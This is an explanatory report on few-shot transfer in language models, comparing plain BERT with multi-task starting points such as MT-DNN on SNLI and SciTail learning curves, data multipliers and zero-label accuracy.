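# Few-shot transfer in language models: accuracy, the share of training data used, and where the gains fade

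## Labelled data, fine-tuning and starting points

Few-shot transfer means adapting a trained model to a new task with only a few labelled examples of that task. A labelled example is an input together with its right answer, such as a film review marked positive or a pair of sentences marked as contradicting each other. Language models get most of their training from raw text, which exists in enormous quantities and needs no labels. Labelled examples are harder to get because someone has to read each item and decide on the answer, so it matters in practice how many a new task needs.

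Labelling data can take a lot of work. Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018), in *SCITAIL*, built a dataset from school science questions by having five crowd workers judge each of 115,564 sentences, which yielded 27,026 usable examples. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, called it "prohibitively expensive" to collect labels for every new task or domain. But Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, put labelled examples into the prompts of five small open models, without further training, and found that a few representative examples worked about as well as a larger number, or better, though this varied with the model and the dataset. These findings are compatible because the number of labels a task needs depends heavily on what the model could do before it received any. In this report,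 the target task is the new task, and the starting point is the set of weights from which training on it begins.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

BERT, a language model from Google, is the usual example. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model in two stages, beginning with pretraining. They took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15 percent of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. In a second pretraining exercise, the network received two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the source. Researchers call this training self-supervised because the text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it.

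Fine-tuning, the second stage, continues the training on labelled examples of the target task. One thing has to change first. The pretrained network predicts words, and the target task needs labels. Devlin and colleagues therefore add an output head, a small layer that turns the network's internal representation of the input into class labels. BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, represents an input as a vector C of 768 numbers. The head is a matrix W with one row of 768 weights for each label, and the predicted probabilities are

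p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

where softmax rescales the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The loss on an example is −log p(right label), which is zero if all the probability sits on the right label and grows as that probability shrinks. Each training step computes the loss on a small batch of examples (32 in these experiments) and moves every weight in the model slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

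For a task with three labels, the head has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, roughly 0.002 percent of the about 110 million in BERT-base. But the head starts from random values, so before fine-tuning its answers are arbitrary, however good the model's other weights are. Fine-tuning on a few target labels has to set the head and adjust everything beneath it at the same time. Some heads are larger. For sentence pairs, Liu and colleagues used one that refines its prediction over several steps, so a comparison meant to test only two models' earlier training may also reflect differences in their heads.

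### Drawing a learning curve

Researchers usually split a labelled dataset into three parts. They fine-tune on the training set, compare settings on the development set, and measure the final score on the test set. Devlin and colleagues, for example, tried four learning rates on each task and kept the one that did best on the development set. The test set has to be separate because the best of several runs on the development set is best partly by luck, so its development score is slightly too high. This matters most when data is scarce. The larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so Devlin and colleagues ran it several times and kept the run with the best development score.

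A learning curve plots accuracy or loss on the target task against the number of target examples used for training. To draw one, a researcher fine-tunes a model on a random subset of the training set, measures its accuracy, then repeats this from the same starting point with a larger subset. The development and test sets stay at full size. Liu and colleagues used 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 percent of the training data, sampled five times, and reported the mean accuracy on the development set. In *Conditionally Adaptive Multi-Task Learning*, Pilault, El hattami and Pal (2020) reused these four fractions and the same two target datasets with a different model.

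The data axis of such a curve is normally logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the number of examples by the same factor, here ten. On a linear axis, the first three of those four points, where most of the differences are, would crowd into the leftmost tenth of the plot.

The vertical distance between the two curves is the accuracy gap, the difference in accuracy between two starting points at the same number of target examples. The horizontal distance gives the data multiplier, which is how many times more target examples the weaker starting point needs to reach the same accuracy. A small gap can go with a large multiplier, because where both curves have flattened out, the weaker starting point may need many more labels to gain half a point of accuracy. At the full training set, the multiplier can't be measured because the weaker starting point has no more examples to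 use.

### Natural language inference and its datasets

Much of the evidence on starting points comes from natural language inference, a task in which the model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators the example of a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field". This caption entails "There are animals outdoors", is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch".

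A hypothesis contradicts a premise in this dataset if it cannot be true of the same photo. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences in which a boat sinks in the Pacific and a boat sinks in the Atlantic. These contradict each other only if both are about the same boat and the same event. Because the annotators wrote every hypothesis as another caption for the same picture, paired sentences can largely be assumed to describe the same event. Other datasets may follow a different convention, so a model could read English well and still need some target labels to learn which one applies.

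This work produced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). All but a few thousand of its premises are photo captions. About 2,500 crowd workers wrote hypotheses, one for each label, so the three labels are nearly balanced. The training set has 550,152 pairs, or 549,367 after removing those without an agreed label.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, thought captions too simple and too uniform. Their MultiNLI draws its premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. The training set contains only five of these genres. The development and test sets cover all ten, with "matched" scores for the genres in the training data and "mismatched" scores for the others. Williams and colleagues otherwise followed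 the SNLI procedure closely. Because the instructions were similar, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, conclude that the three labels can be assumed to mean the same thing in both datasets. This matters when MultiNLI is one of the source tasks (the labelled tasks used to prepare a starting point) and SNLI is the target.

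SciTail, the dataset of Khot and colleagues, is further away. They made each hypothesis by turning a science question and its correct answer into a statement, and took the premises from web sentences. One hypothesis is that stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes. A sentence about thin, hollow tubes in the xylem entails it, but an instruction to cut plant stems and insert them into tubing does not, although it has many of the same words. The only labels are "entails" and "neutral", because they dropped the contradiction category after contradictions hardly ever turned up in the pilot.

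| Dataset | Source of premises | Labels | Training pairs | 0.1 percent of them | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | ten genres of English | 3 | 392,702 | 393 | about 33% |
| SNLI | photo captions | 3 | 549,367 | 549 | about 33% |
| SciTail | web sentences | 2 | 23,596 | 23 | about 50% (development), 60% (test) |

Chance level is the accuracy a model can get without reading the sentences. With three equally common labels, it is one in three. Always giving the most common label does slightly better, scoring 34.3 percent on SNLI and 36.5 percent on matched MultiNLI, according to Williams and colleagues. On SciTail, chance level differs between the development and test sets. The development set has 657 "entails" pairs and 647 neutral ones, so always giving the same label gets about half of them right. In the test set, 1,284 of the 2,126 pairs are neutral, so a model that always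 answers "neutral" scores 60 percent. An accuracy of 60 percent is therefore about 10 points above chance on the development set but no better than chance on the test set.

A model can also score above chance by learning simple word associations instead of inference. Bowman and colleagues examined a simple classifier based on word pairs and trained on 100 SNLI examples. One of its strongest rules was that "playing" implies "outside", which is likely to hold in a collection of photo captions where most scenes are outdoors.

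The fifth column of the table matters because the same percentage of two datasets can be very different numbers of examples. At 0.1 percent, a model gets 549 pairs from SNLI and 23 from SciTail. A random draw of 23 SciTail pairs will contain, on average, about eight labelled "entails" and fifteen labelled "neutral". A model would need 2.3 percent of SciTail to get 549 pairs. Liu and colleagues give the right counts in their table, but a sentence in their text mistakenly gives 23 samples as 0.1 percent of SNLI.

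### Three starting points

The idea of training a model on one dataset to reduce the labels needed for another is older than BERT. Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM, an earlier type of network that processes a sentence word by word, on SNLI and then transferred it to SICK, an inference dataset with about 4,500 training examples. The network scored 46.7 percent on SICK when trained only on SNLI, 71.3 percent when trained only on SICK, and 80.8 percent when trained on SNLI and then SICK. The same method did not give competitive results on a third dataset, which had 800 training examples in an unfamiliar genre.

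Two 2018 papers presented the need for fewer labels as an advantage of pretraining on raw text. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a pretrained network whose outputs serve as extra input to a separate model. ELMo's own weights stay fixed while that model trains on the target task. On semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom, a model with ELMo and 1 percent of the training data did about as well as the same model without ELMo and 10 percent. With all of SNLI, ELMo added just 0.7 points. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) fine-tuned the pretrained network itself, a method called ULMFiT. With 100 labelled examples, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on 10 times as many for film reviews and 20 times as many for news articles. The factor of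 100 given in the abstract is for film reviews and for a model that had also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

Those comparisons were between pretraining and no pretraining. Once nearly everyone pretrained, the open question was which pretrained weights to start from. Later studies mostly compare three kinds.

A plain start is a model that has had only self-supervised pretraining and no training on labelled tasks, such as the original BERT released by Devlin and colleagues.

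A multi-task start is a pretrained model trained further on several labelled source tasks jointly. Liu and colleagues built one, MT-DNN, by training BERT on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding datasets that includes MultiNLI. MT-DNN has one shared network and a separate output head for each task.

A meta-learned start is also a pretrained model trained further on source tasks, but this training is meant to produce weights that work well on a new task after a few gradient steps. It therefore repeatedly simulates fine-tuning on small samples, whereas multi-task training only lowers the loss on the source tasks.

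"Few-shot" refers only to the number of labelled examples from the target task. The nine GLUE training sets contain roughly 950,000 labelled examples, including 393,000 MultiNLI pairs labelled under almost the same instructions as SNLI. MT-DNN had already been trained on GLUE data when Liu and colleagues compared it with plain BERT on SNLI. Its accuracy was about 30 points higher than BERT's with 0.1 percent of the SNLI training data, and half a point higher with all of it.

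## Accuracy at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 percent of the training data

The 30-point difference comes from an experiment in the MT-DNN paper. Liu and colleagues compared plain BERT-base with MT-DNN as starting points for SNLI and SciTail, two datasets outside GLUE.

Multi-task training used small batches drawn from the nine GLUE datasets and shuffled together. Each batch held examples from a single task and updated both the shared network and that task's output head. Larger datasets filled more batches, so MultiNLI and a set of Quora question pairs together supplied nearly four-fifths of the updates.

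Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned from both starting points at the four data fractions. The accuracies below are means on the development set over the five random samples. The paper lists one set of training settings, with a learning rate of 0.00005, batches of 32 examples and at most five passes through the data.

| SNLI | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 549 | 5,493 | 54,936 | 549,367 |
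| BERT, accuracy (%) | 52.5 | 78.1 | 86.7 | 91.0 |
| MT-DNN, accuracy (%) | 82.1 | 85.2 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Accuracy gap (points) | 29.6 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

| SciTail | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 23 | 235 | 2,359 | 23,596 |
| BERT, accuracy (%) | 51.2 | 82.2 | 90.5 | 94.3 |
| MT-DNN, accuracy (%) | 81.9 | 88.3 | 91.1 | 95.7 |
| Accuracy gap (points) | 30.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

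Liu and colleagues also give test scores for models trained on the full training sets. On SNLI, BERT-base reached 90.8 percent and MT-DNN 91.1, a gap of 0.3 points. On SciTail, the scores were 92.0 and 94.1, a gap of 2.1 points. With the larger version of BERT, the gap was 0.6 points on both datasets. Liu and colleagues report results for the smaller fractions only with BERT-base.

### How the gap shrinks

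On SNLI, the accuracy gap between MT-DNN and BERT shrinks by a factor of about four with each tenfold increase in training data, roughly a power law with an exponent of −0.6. Most of the change comes from BERT, whose accuracy rises by 25.6 points over the first tenfold increase, 8.6 over the second and 4.3 over the third. MT-DNN gains 3.1, 3.2 and 3.1 points, so its curve is almost a straight line on a logarithmic data axis. BERT has the steeper curve at every step and would be the faster learner by that measure. MT-DNN is ahead because its accuracy is already 82 percent with 0.1 percent of the data, the smallest share measured.

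BERT's accuracy curve levels off on MultiNLI as well as SNLI. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) found that BERT came close to its final MultiNLI accuracy after about 40,000 examples, which they called a surprisingly high number for a pretrained model. But a network of the same design without pretraining reached only 66.3 percent after training on the whole MultiNLI set, so even plain BERT owes a lot to its pretraining.

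The pattern on SciTail is less regular. The gap falls by a factor of five, then by a factor of ten, and then more than doubles, from 0.6 points to 1.4. The SciTail development set has only 1,304 sentence pairs, so these last two gaps amount to about 8 and 18 pairs. The final increase could easily be noise in one of the two gaps, though the 2.1-point gap on the test set makes it unlikely that there is no advantage at full data.

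A one-point gain in accuracy matters more when few errors remain, so it also helps to compare errors. On SNLI, MT-DNN makes 62, 32, 13 and 6 percent fewer errors than BERT with 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 percent of the training data, respectively. On SciTail, the reductions are 63, 34, 6 and 25 percent. With all the training data, the multi-task start therefore adds almost nothing on SNLI but still removes a quarter of the errors on SciTail.

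Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared datasets of different sizes within GLUE, using the larger BERT. On RTE, an inference dataset with 2,500 training examples, MT-DNN raised test accuracy from 70.1 to 81.4 percent. On MultiNLI, which has 393,000, MT-DNN and BERT both scored 86.7 percent on the matched test set. This is weaker evidence than the learning curves, which vary the amount of data within a single task, because RTE and MultiNLI differ in more than size and MT-DNN had trained on both during its multi-task stage.

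### Later runs of the same protocol

Three later papers used the same two target tasks and the same four fractions. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds two penalties to the training loss. One grows when a tiny change to a sentence's numerical representation changes the model's prediction, and the other grows when an update moves the predictions far from those of the previous step. Both should keep a large model from fitting a small dataset too closely. Jiang, He and colleagues used this method to train a starting model on several tasks, but limited computing power restricted them to five of the GLUE tasks, including MultiNLI.

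In *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Liang, Zuo and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on a source task, scored each component by how strongly the loss depended on it, and deleted those with the lowest scores. They then reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values and trained again. They trained two starting models on MultiNLI alone, one with this pruning and one without. Another starting model, Ticket-Share, combines pruning with multi-task training, so that training on each GLUE task updates only the components needed for that task.

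Pilault and colleagues kept the lower half of BERT fixed and added modules whose behaviour depends on a learned vector for each task. To choose a vector for a new task, they tried those of the GLUE tasks on the new task's development set and kept the one that worked best, so they used more labels from the new task than the 23 or 549 in the training sample. They used a single random seed throughout.

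| Starting point | Reported by | SNLI 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% | SciTail 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Liu and colleagues | 52.5 | 78.1 | 86.7 | 91.0 | 51.2 | 82.2 | 90.5 | 94.3 |
| MT-DNN | Liu and colleagues | 82.1 | 85.2 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 91.1 | 95.7 |
| MT-DNN with SMART | Jiang and colleagues | 82.7 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 91.6 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 91.3 | 96.1 |
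| BERT trained on MultiNLI | Liang and colleagues | 82.1 | 85.1 | 88.4 | 90.7 | 80.6 | 88.8 | 92.0 | 95.7 |
| The same, pruned | Liang and colleagues | 82.9 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 91.4 | 82.9 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 96.2 |
| Ticket-Share | Liang and colleagues | 83.3 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 83.1 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 96.5 |
| CA-MTL | Pilault and colleagues | 82.8 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 83.2 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 95.6 |

With 0.1 percent of the SNLI training data (549 pairs), the six starting models already trained on labelled source tasks all score between 82.1 and 83.3 percent. On SciTail they score between 80.6 and 83.2 percent. Pruning, extra penalties and task vectors add only one or two points here, while prior training on any labelled source tasks adds about 30. On SNLI, the model previously trained only on MultiNLI does as well as one trained on all of GLUE.

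The table's seven rows are not fully independent evidence, because they share one set of results for plain BERT. Pilault and colleagues credit their BERT figures to the 2019 experiment. The BERT figures in the SMART paper match that experiment to the last decimal in all eight cells, so they almost certainly come from there too. Liang and colleagues give no BERT figures for these fractions, and they trained on the data subsets released with the MT-DNN code. A problem with the 2019 BERT runs on 549 or 23 examples would affect every one of these comparisons.

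Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned plain BERT with SMART, but on these two datasets they report only full-data results. It scored 91.4 percent on the SNLI development set, practically the same as MT-DNN, and 94.8 on SciTail, about a point below. When labels are plentiful, a better fine-tuning method can therefore provide nearly all the benefit of starting from a multi-task model, at least on SNLI. The paper does not show how much of the 30-point gap SMART would close at 0.1 percent.

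A few numbers in the original tables conflict. Pilault and colleagues repeat MT-DNN's SciTail scores in its SNLI columns, so it appears to reach 95.7 percent on SNLI. Liang and colleagues give MT-DNN 91.1 percent when trained on all of SNLI, which is its test score in the 2019 paper, and they overstate the sizes of the two largest SciTail samples tenfold. In the SMART paper, MT-DNN scores 95.8 percent when trained on all of SciTail, rather than 95.7.

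### Counting the labels saved

The accuracy gap answers the question of someone who has a fixed number of labels and wants the best model. Someone who needs a certain accuracy and has to pay for labels would rather know the data multiplier. Write A(n) for the accuracy of the plain start after n target examples, and B(n) for that of the multi-task start. The data multiplier is then

multiplier(n) = n′ / n, where A(n′) = B(n).

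In words, n′ is the number of examples with which the plain start catches up. It usually falls between two measured points, so finding it takes an assumption about the curve there. The simplest is a straight line on the logarithmic axis. If BERT scores a₁ with n₁ examples and a₂ with n₂, it reaches an accuracy a between them at

n′ = n₁ × (n₂ / n₁)^((a − a₁) / (a₂ − a₁)).

MT-DNN reaches 82.1 percent accuracy on SNLI with 549 training pairs. BERT scores 78.1 percent with 5,493 pairs and 86.7 percent with 54,936. MT-DNN's score is 4.0 points into that 8.6-point gap, or 0.465 of the way. If BERT's accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, BERT would need 5,493 × 10^0.465, or about 16,000 pairs, to match MT-DNN. That is about 29 times as many as MT-DNN used.

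| | SNLI 0.1% | 1% | 10% | SciTail 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap (points) | 29.6 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 30.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Examples BERT needs to catch up | 16,000 | 36,800 | 136,500 | 230 | 1,280 | 3,390 |
| Data multiplier | 29 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 10 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Labels saved | 15,500 | 31,300 | 81,600 | 210 | 1,050 | 1,030 |

The accuracy gaps at 0.1 percent of the training data are almost equal on the two datasets, but the savings in labels are very different. On SNLI, the gap is 29.6 points and the saving is a factor of 29, or about 15,500 labels. On SciTail, the gap is slightly larger, but the saving is a factor of 10, or about 210 labels, which one person could probably write in a day or two.

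The reason is the steepness of BERT's curve. BERT's accuracy rises 31 points between 23 and 235 SciTail pairs, so one tenfold increase in training data makes up the whole difference. On SNLI, the first tenfold increase adds 25.6 points, which leaves BERT four points short. The curve is much flatter by then, so gaining those four points requires another 10,500 labels.

For the same reason, as the share of training data grows, the number of labels saved on SNLI rises while the accuracy gap and the multiplier fall. At 10 percent of the data, the gap is only 1.7 points, but BERT would need over 80,000 more labelled pairs to close it. To match MT-DNN at the full training set, BERT would need about 1.3 times the data on SNLI and 2.3 times on SciTail if its curve kept the slope of its last segment, and more if the curve kept flattening.

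These multipliers are rough. Without the straight-line assumption, and assuming only that more data does not make BERT worse, the measured points put the SNLI multiplier at 0.1 percent between 10 and 100. The SciTail multiplier is at most about 10 and could be well below that. MT-DNN's score of 81.9 percent is just under BERT's at 235 pairs, but BERT might have come close to that score with 100 pairs and then levelled off. Testing BERT at a few more sizes between 23 and 235 pairs would show whether it did.

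Small errors in accuracy also change the multiplier a lot where the curve is flat. The multiplier would be 1.9 if MT-DNN's score at 10 percent of SNLI were half a point lower, and 3.2 if it were half a point higher. The accuracy gap is less useful for budgeting but needs no interpolation, so it makes sense to report both.

### Single numbers for a whole curve

Papers that compare many starting points often summarize each learning curve as a single number, which can be done in several ways. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) describe these as slices through a plot of loss against the number of examples. A vertical slice gives the loss at a fixed number of examples. A horizontal slice gives the number of examples needed to reach a fixed loss, which they call the sample complexity. The data multiplier is the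 ratio of two sample complexities.

If the target is set in accuracy instead of loss, the SNLI curves show MT-DNN reaching 85 percent with about 4,700 training pairs and BERT with about 34,800. To reach 90 percent, they need about 180,000 and 322,000. MT-DNN's advantage is more than sevenfold at the lower target and less than twofold at the higher one, so even this measure depends on a choice. Whitney and colleagues argue that the choice is at least explicit. The evaluator has to state what accuracy would count as success, and a method that never reaches it doesn't receive a misleading score.

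Another option is the area under the learning curve, which averages accuracy over dataset sizes. The result depends heavily on the choice of axis and is hard to interpret unless the axis is stated. Joining the four SNLI points with straight lines on a logarithmic axis gives MT-DNN an average advantage of about 8 percentage points, while doing the same on a linear axis gives 1.6. The linear average is smaller because it weights every additional example equally, and nine-tenths of the examples come after the 10 percent mark, where the two models have nearly the same accuracy.

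Yogatama and colleagues use a summary from information theory, the online code length. Suppose Alice has a set of sentence pairs with their labels, Bob has only the pairs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. They agree beforehand on a starting point, a training procedure and the random seeds. Alice sends the first block of labels with a code that treats all K labels as equally likely, at a cost of log₂ K bits each, or 1.58 bits when there are three. Both then train on that block and end up with identical models. From here on, a label to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits if p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits if p is 0.1. After each block, both train again on everything sent so far. The total is

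L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, model trained on the earlier blocks)

where n₁ is the size of the first block and the sum runs over all later examples. A start that predicts well after few examples produces a short code. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses the same block-by-block scheme and relates the result to the area under the learning curve.

Yogatama and colleagues applied this to SQuAD, a dataset in which the model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They compared BERT with a version that had also trained on several labelled source tasks, including other question-answering datasets. After training on all of SQuAD, BERT scored 86.5 on F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer, and the version with extra training scored 87.1. But the extra training reduced the code length from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits. The effect was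 similar but smaller for ELMo, the older pretrained model. Its F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.3, and its code length fell from 113.0 to 54.5 kilobits.

A final score would not have shown this difference. Yogatama and colleagues attribute much of the saving to the output head, so the result does not establish that the source tasks made BERT's later learning three times as efficient. The other question-answering datasets had already trained the head that SQuAD uses, so this model could predict the first block of 10,000 answers. Plain BERT started with a randomly initialised head, and its predictions for that block were worse than treating all answers as equally likely, so it had to use the uniform code. The extra bits used for that block stay in the total, however good the model becomes afterwards.

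Any single number is also inadequate if the curves cross, because the better representation then depends on the amount of training data. Whitney and colleagues give an artificial example in which each input is a string of d bits, and the label says whether a fixed but unknown subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation of the input is the correct label, flipped at random, for example 10 percent of the time. It allows 90 percent accuracy after very few examples, but more data brings no improvement. The other representation is the raw string. It is useless at first, but d suitably varied examples are enough to identify the subset exactly and reach 100 percent accuracy. The noisy label is therefore the better representation until there are about d examples, after which the raw string is better.

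They also found such reversals with real data. In these experiments, they kept each pretrained representation fixed and trained a small network on top of it. On images of handwritten digits, features from a network trained to compress those same images gave the lowest loss with 60 examples and the highest with about 32,000. Features from a network trained on photographs of objects ranked in the middle with 60 examples and first with about 32,000. They also compared three layers of ELMo on labelling words with their part of speech. The lowest layer had the shortest code with 461 examples and by far the longest with 474,838.

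BERT and MT-DNN keep the same ranking at all four fractions tested on both datasets, but the rankings of some better starting models change with the amount of training data. On SciTail, BERT trained on MultiNLI alone is 1.3 points behind MT-DNN with 23 pairs, 0.5 points ahead with 235 and 0.9 points ahead with 2,359. CA-MTL beats the SMART version of MT-DNN on both datasets at 0.1 percent and loses to it on both at 100 percent. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but papers in this area rank their methods by differences of this size.

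### From higher accuracy to faster learning

Liu and colleagues introduced their experiment as a test of "fast adaptation to new tasks and domains". Pilault and colleagues likewise took higher scores at 0.1 and 1 percent as evidence that their model adapts faster than its rival. The reasoning is natural enough. Two models receive the same 549 labelled pairs, one ends up at 82 percent and the other at 52, and so the first must be better at learning new tasks from few examples. As an argument about starting points in general, it needs four premises:

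1. MT-DNN learned its accuracy at 0.1 percent from the few target labels.
2. Both starts had a fair trial, and the difference between them exceeds chance variation.
3. The way the better start trained on its source tasks made the difference, and not merely the extra labelled data.
4. The result carries over to other tasks, data sizes and models.

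## What the model can do before it sees a target label

The first premise is that MT-DNN learned its 82 percent accuracy on SNLI from the 549 labelled pairs. A curve whose first point is at 549 pairs can't confirm this, because the model may have had most of that accuracy already. Zero-label accuracy is the accuracy on the target task before any training on target labels. If B(n) is MT-DNN's accuracy after n target examples, then

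B(n) = B(0) + [B(n) − B(0)]

A model's score with 0.1 percent of the training data is its score before it sees any target labels plus the gain from those labels. "Fast adaptation" is a claim about the gain.

### From MultiNLI to SNLI

Liu and colleagues do not report MT-DNN's accuracy before it sees any target labels. But one of its source tasks is MultiNLI, which has the same three labels as SNLI and nearly the same annotation instructions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained six models on MultiNLI alone and tested them on SNLI. Five scored between 63.8 and 69.1 percent, and the sixth, BERT-base, scored 80.4 percent. MT-DNN scored 82.1 percent after training on 549 SNLI pairs, only 1.7 points higher than BERT-base.

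For plain BERT, the same 549 pairs raised accuracy from about 33.3 percent, which is chance, to 52.5, a rise of 19.2 points. The 29.6-point gap between the two models therefore splits into a difference in height and a difference in rise:

29.6 = (80.4 − 33.3) + (1.7 − 19.2) = 47.1 − 17.5

On these figures, MT-DNN starts 47 points ahead and loses more than a third of that lead over the first 549 pairs, so the remaining lead comes entirely from its higher starting accuracy. Its smaller gain doesn't make it a worse learner, since the examples it still gets wrong are probably harder.

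This calculation combines results from two papers that used different evaluation sets and models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the SNLI test set, and Liu and colleagues used the development set. This matters little, because when BERT and MT-DNN are trained on all of SNLI, each model's scores on the two sets are within half a point of each other. MT-DNN also trained on several other GLUE tasks besides MultiNLI. But the extra tasks do not explain the result, because the BERT that Liang and colleagues trained on MultiNLI alone also scored 82.1 percent with 549 SNLI pairs.

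The larger problem is that zero-label scores vary between experiments. *A Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning Framework for Low-Resource Natural Language Inference* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports 77.4 percent for BERT and 78.5 for MT-DNN on the same transfer from MultiNLI to SNLI. With that MT-DNN score, the rise would be 3.6 points instead of 1.7. From SNLI to MultiNLI, BERT scored 75.5 percent in one paper and 67.0 in the other. The rise on SNLI could therefore be one point or five, but it is very unlikely to be close to the 49 points between chance and 82.1 percent.

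Li and colleagues also trained plain BERT on small samples of SNLI. It scored 70.1 percent with 1,500 pairs and 78.7 percent with 3,000. BERT trained only on MultiNLI scored 77.4 percent, so in their experiments 393,000 MultiNLI labels gave about the same accuracy as somewhere between 1,500 and 3,000 SNLI labels.

The two experiments also used different output heads. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept the head that BERT had learned on MultiNLI, while Liu and colleagues removed MT-DNN's GLUE heads before the SNLI experiment and gave both it and BERT a new linear head. MT-DNN therefore did not score 80 percent when it began training on SNLI. Its answers were as arbitrary as plain BERT's, and the 549 pairs raised its accuracy from about chance to 82 percent, though that rise doesn't show that the pairs taught it much.

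### Three groups without names

Suppose a model sorts sentence pairs into three groups that correspond perfectly to "entails", "contradicts" and "neutral", but has no information about which group has which name. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the names. One gets all three right, three get exactly one right, and two get none right. If the labels are equally common, the average accuracy of a random assignment is

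(1 × 100% + 3 × 33.3% + 2 × 0%) / 6 = 33.3%

which is the same as guessing.

One labelled example names one group and leaves a coin toss between the other two, for an average accuracy of 66.7 percent. Once the sample contains two different labels, elimination settles the third, and accuracy is 100 percent. After n random examples, the probability that they all have the same label is 3^(1−n). The expected accuracy for n of one or more is therefore

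1 − 3^(−n)

or 67, 89, 96 and 99 percent after one, two, three and four examples. The learning curve shoots from chance to almost perfect, and yet the model is no better at telling the groups apart than it was at the start.

A real network needs more examples than this. Its groups contain errors, and gradient descent has to fit a head of 2,304 weights rather than assign labels by elimination. But 549 pairs provide about 183 examples of each label, which should be plenty for learning which of the three labels goes with which group.

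Pilault and colleagues report in an appendix that they tested their GLUE-trained model on the SciTail development set before fine-tuning it on SciTail. They used the vector of each GLUE task in turn, apparently with an untrained head. Accuracy was below 50 percent with all nine vectors, and 24.2 percent with MultiNLI's. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so 24.2 is far too low to be explained by chance. Swapping the two labels would make the same predictions 75.8 percent correct. With MultiNLI's vector, the model probably separated the classes fairly well, but the untrained head had them the wrong way round.

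This also casts doubt on how they chose a vector. They kept the one with the highest raw accuracy, 46.9 percent, which came from a sentence similarity task, but its predictions were the closest of the nine to chance. MultiNLI's vector ranked last but may well have contained the most information about SciTail. The model with the chosen vector still reached 83.2 percent after 23 pairs, so the choice can't have done much harm.

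### Where the same labels do not transfer

The transfer from MultiNLI to SNLI works unusually well. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested their models on SICK. It has the same three labels as SNLI and also takes many of its sentences from photo captions. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 55.0 percent on SICK. About 56.5 percent of SICK pairs are neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would have scored higher. Training on SNLI and MultiNLI together raised the score only to 59.1 percent.

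Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suspect that SICK has a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to logical contradiction. Under SNLI's same-photo convention, "A man with no tattoos is getting a massage" contradicts a caption about a man with a tattooed arm. Logically, the two sentences don't contradict each other, because they could describe different men. A model trained on SNLI or MultiNLI has learned a convention that gives wrong answers on SICK, and it needs some SICK labels to learn the narrower notion.

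MultiNLI training seems to help about as much as a few dozen labelled pairs would on SICK and thousands would on SNLI. Li and colleagues found that plain BERT scored 56.7 percent on SICK with 60 labelled pairs. This is only a rough comparison with MultiNLI training, because the test pairs were different.

The SciTail results are harder to interpret because the dataset has only two labels, so the output of a model trained on three must be converted to two. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, trained models on SNLI and tested them on 14 other datasets. For SciTail, they dropped the score for "contradicts" and rescaled the other two. Li and colleagues do not state a rule for this conversion. *DocNLI* (2021) avoids the problem by using a training set with two labels, "entails" and "does not entail".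 It used RoBERTa-large, a bigger and later model than BERT-base.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Zero-label accuracy (%) | Always the most common label (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | SNLI | BERT-base | 80.4 | 34 | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | MT-DNN | 78.5 | 34 | Li and colleagues |
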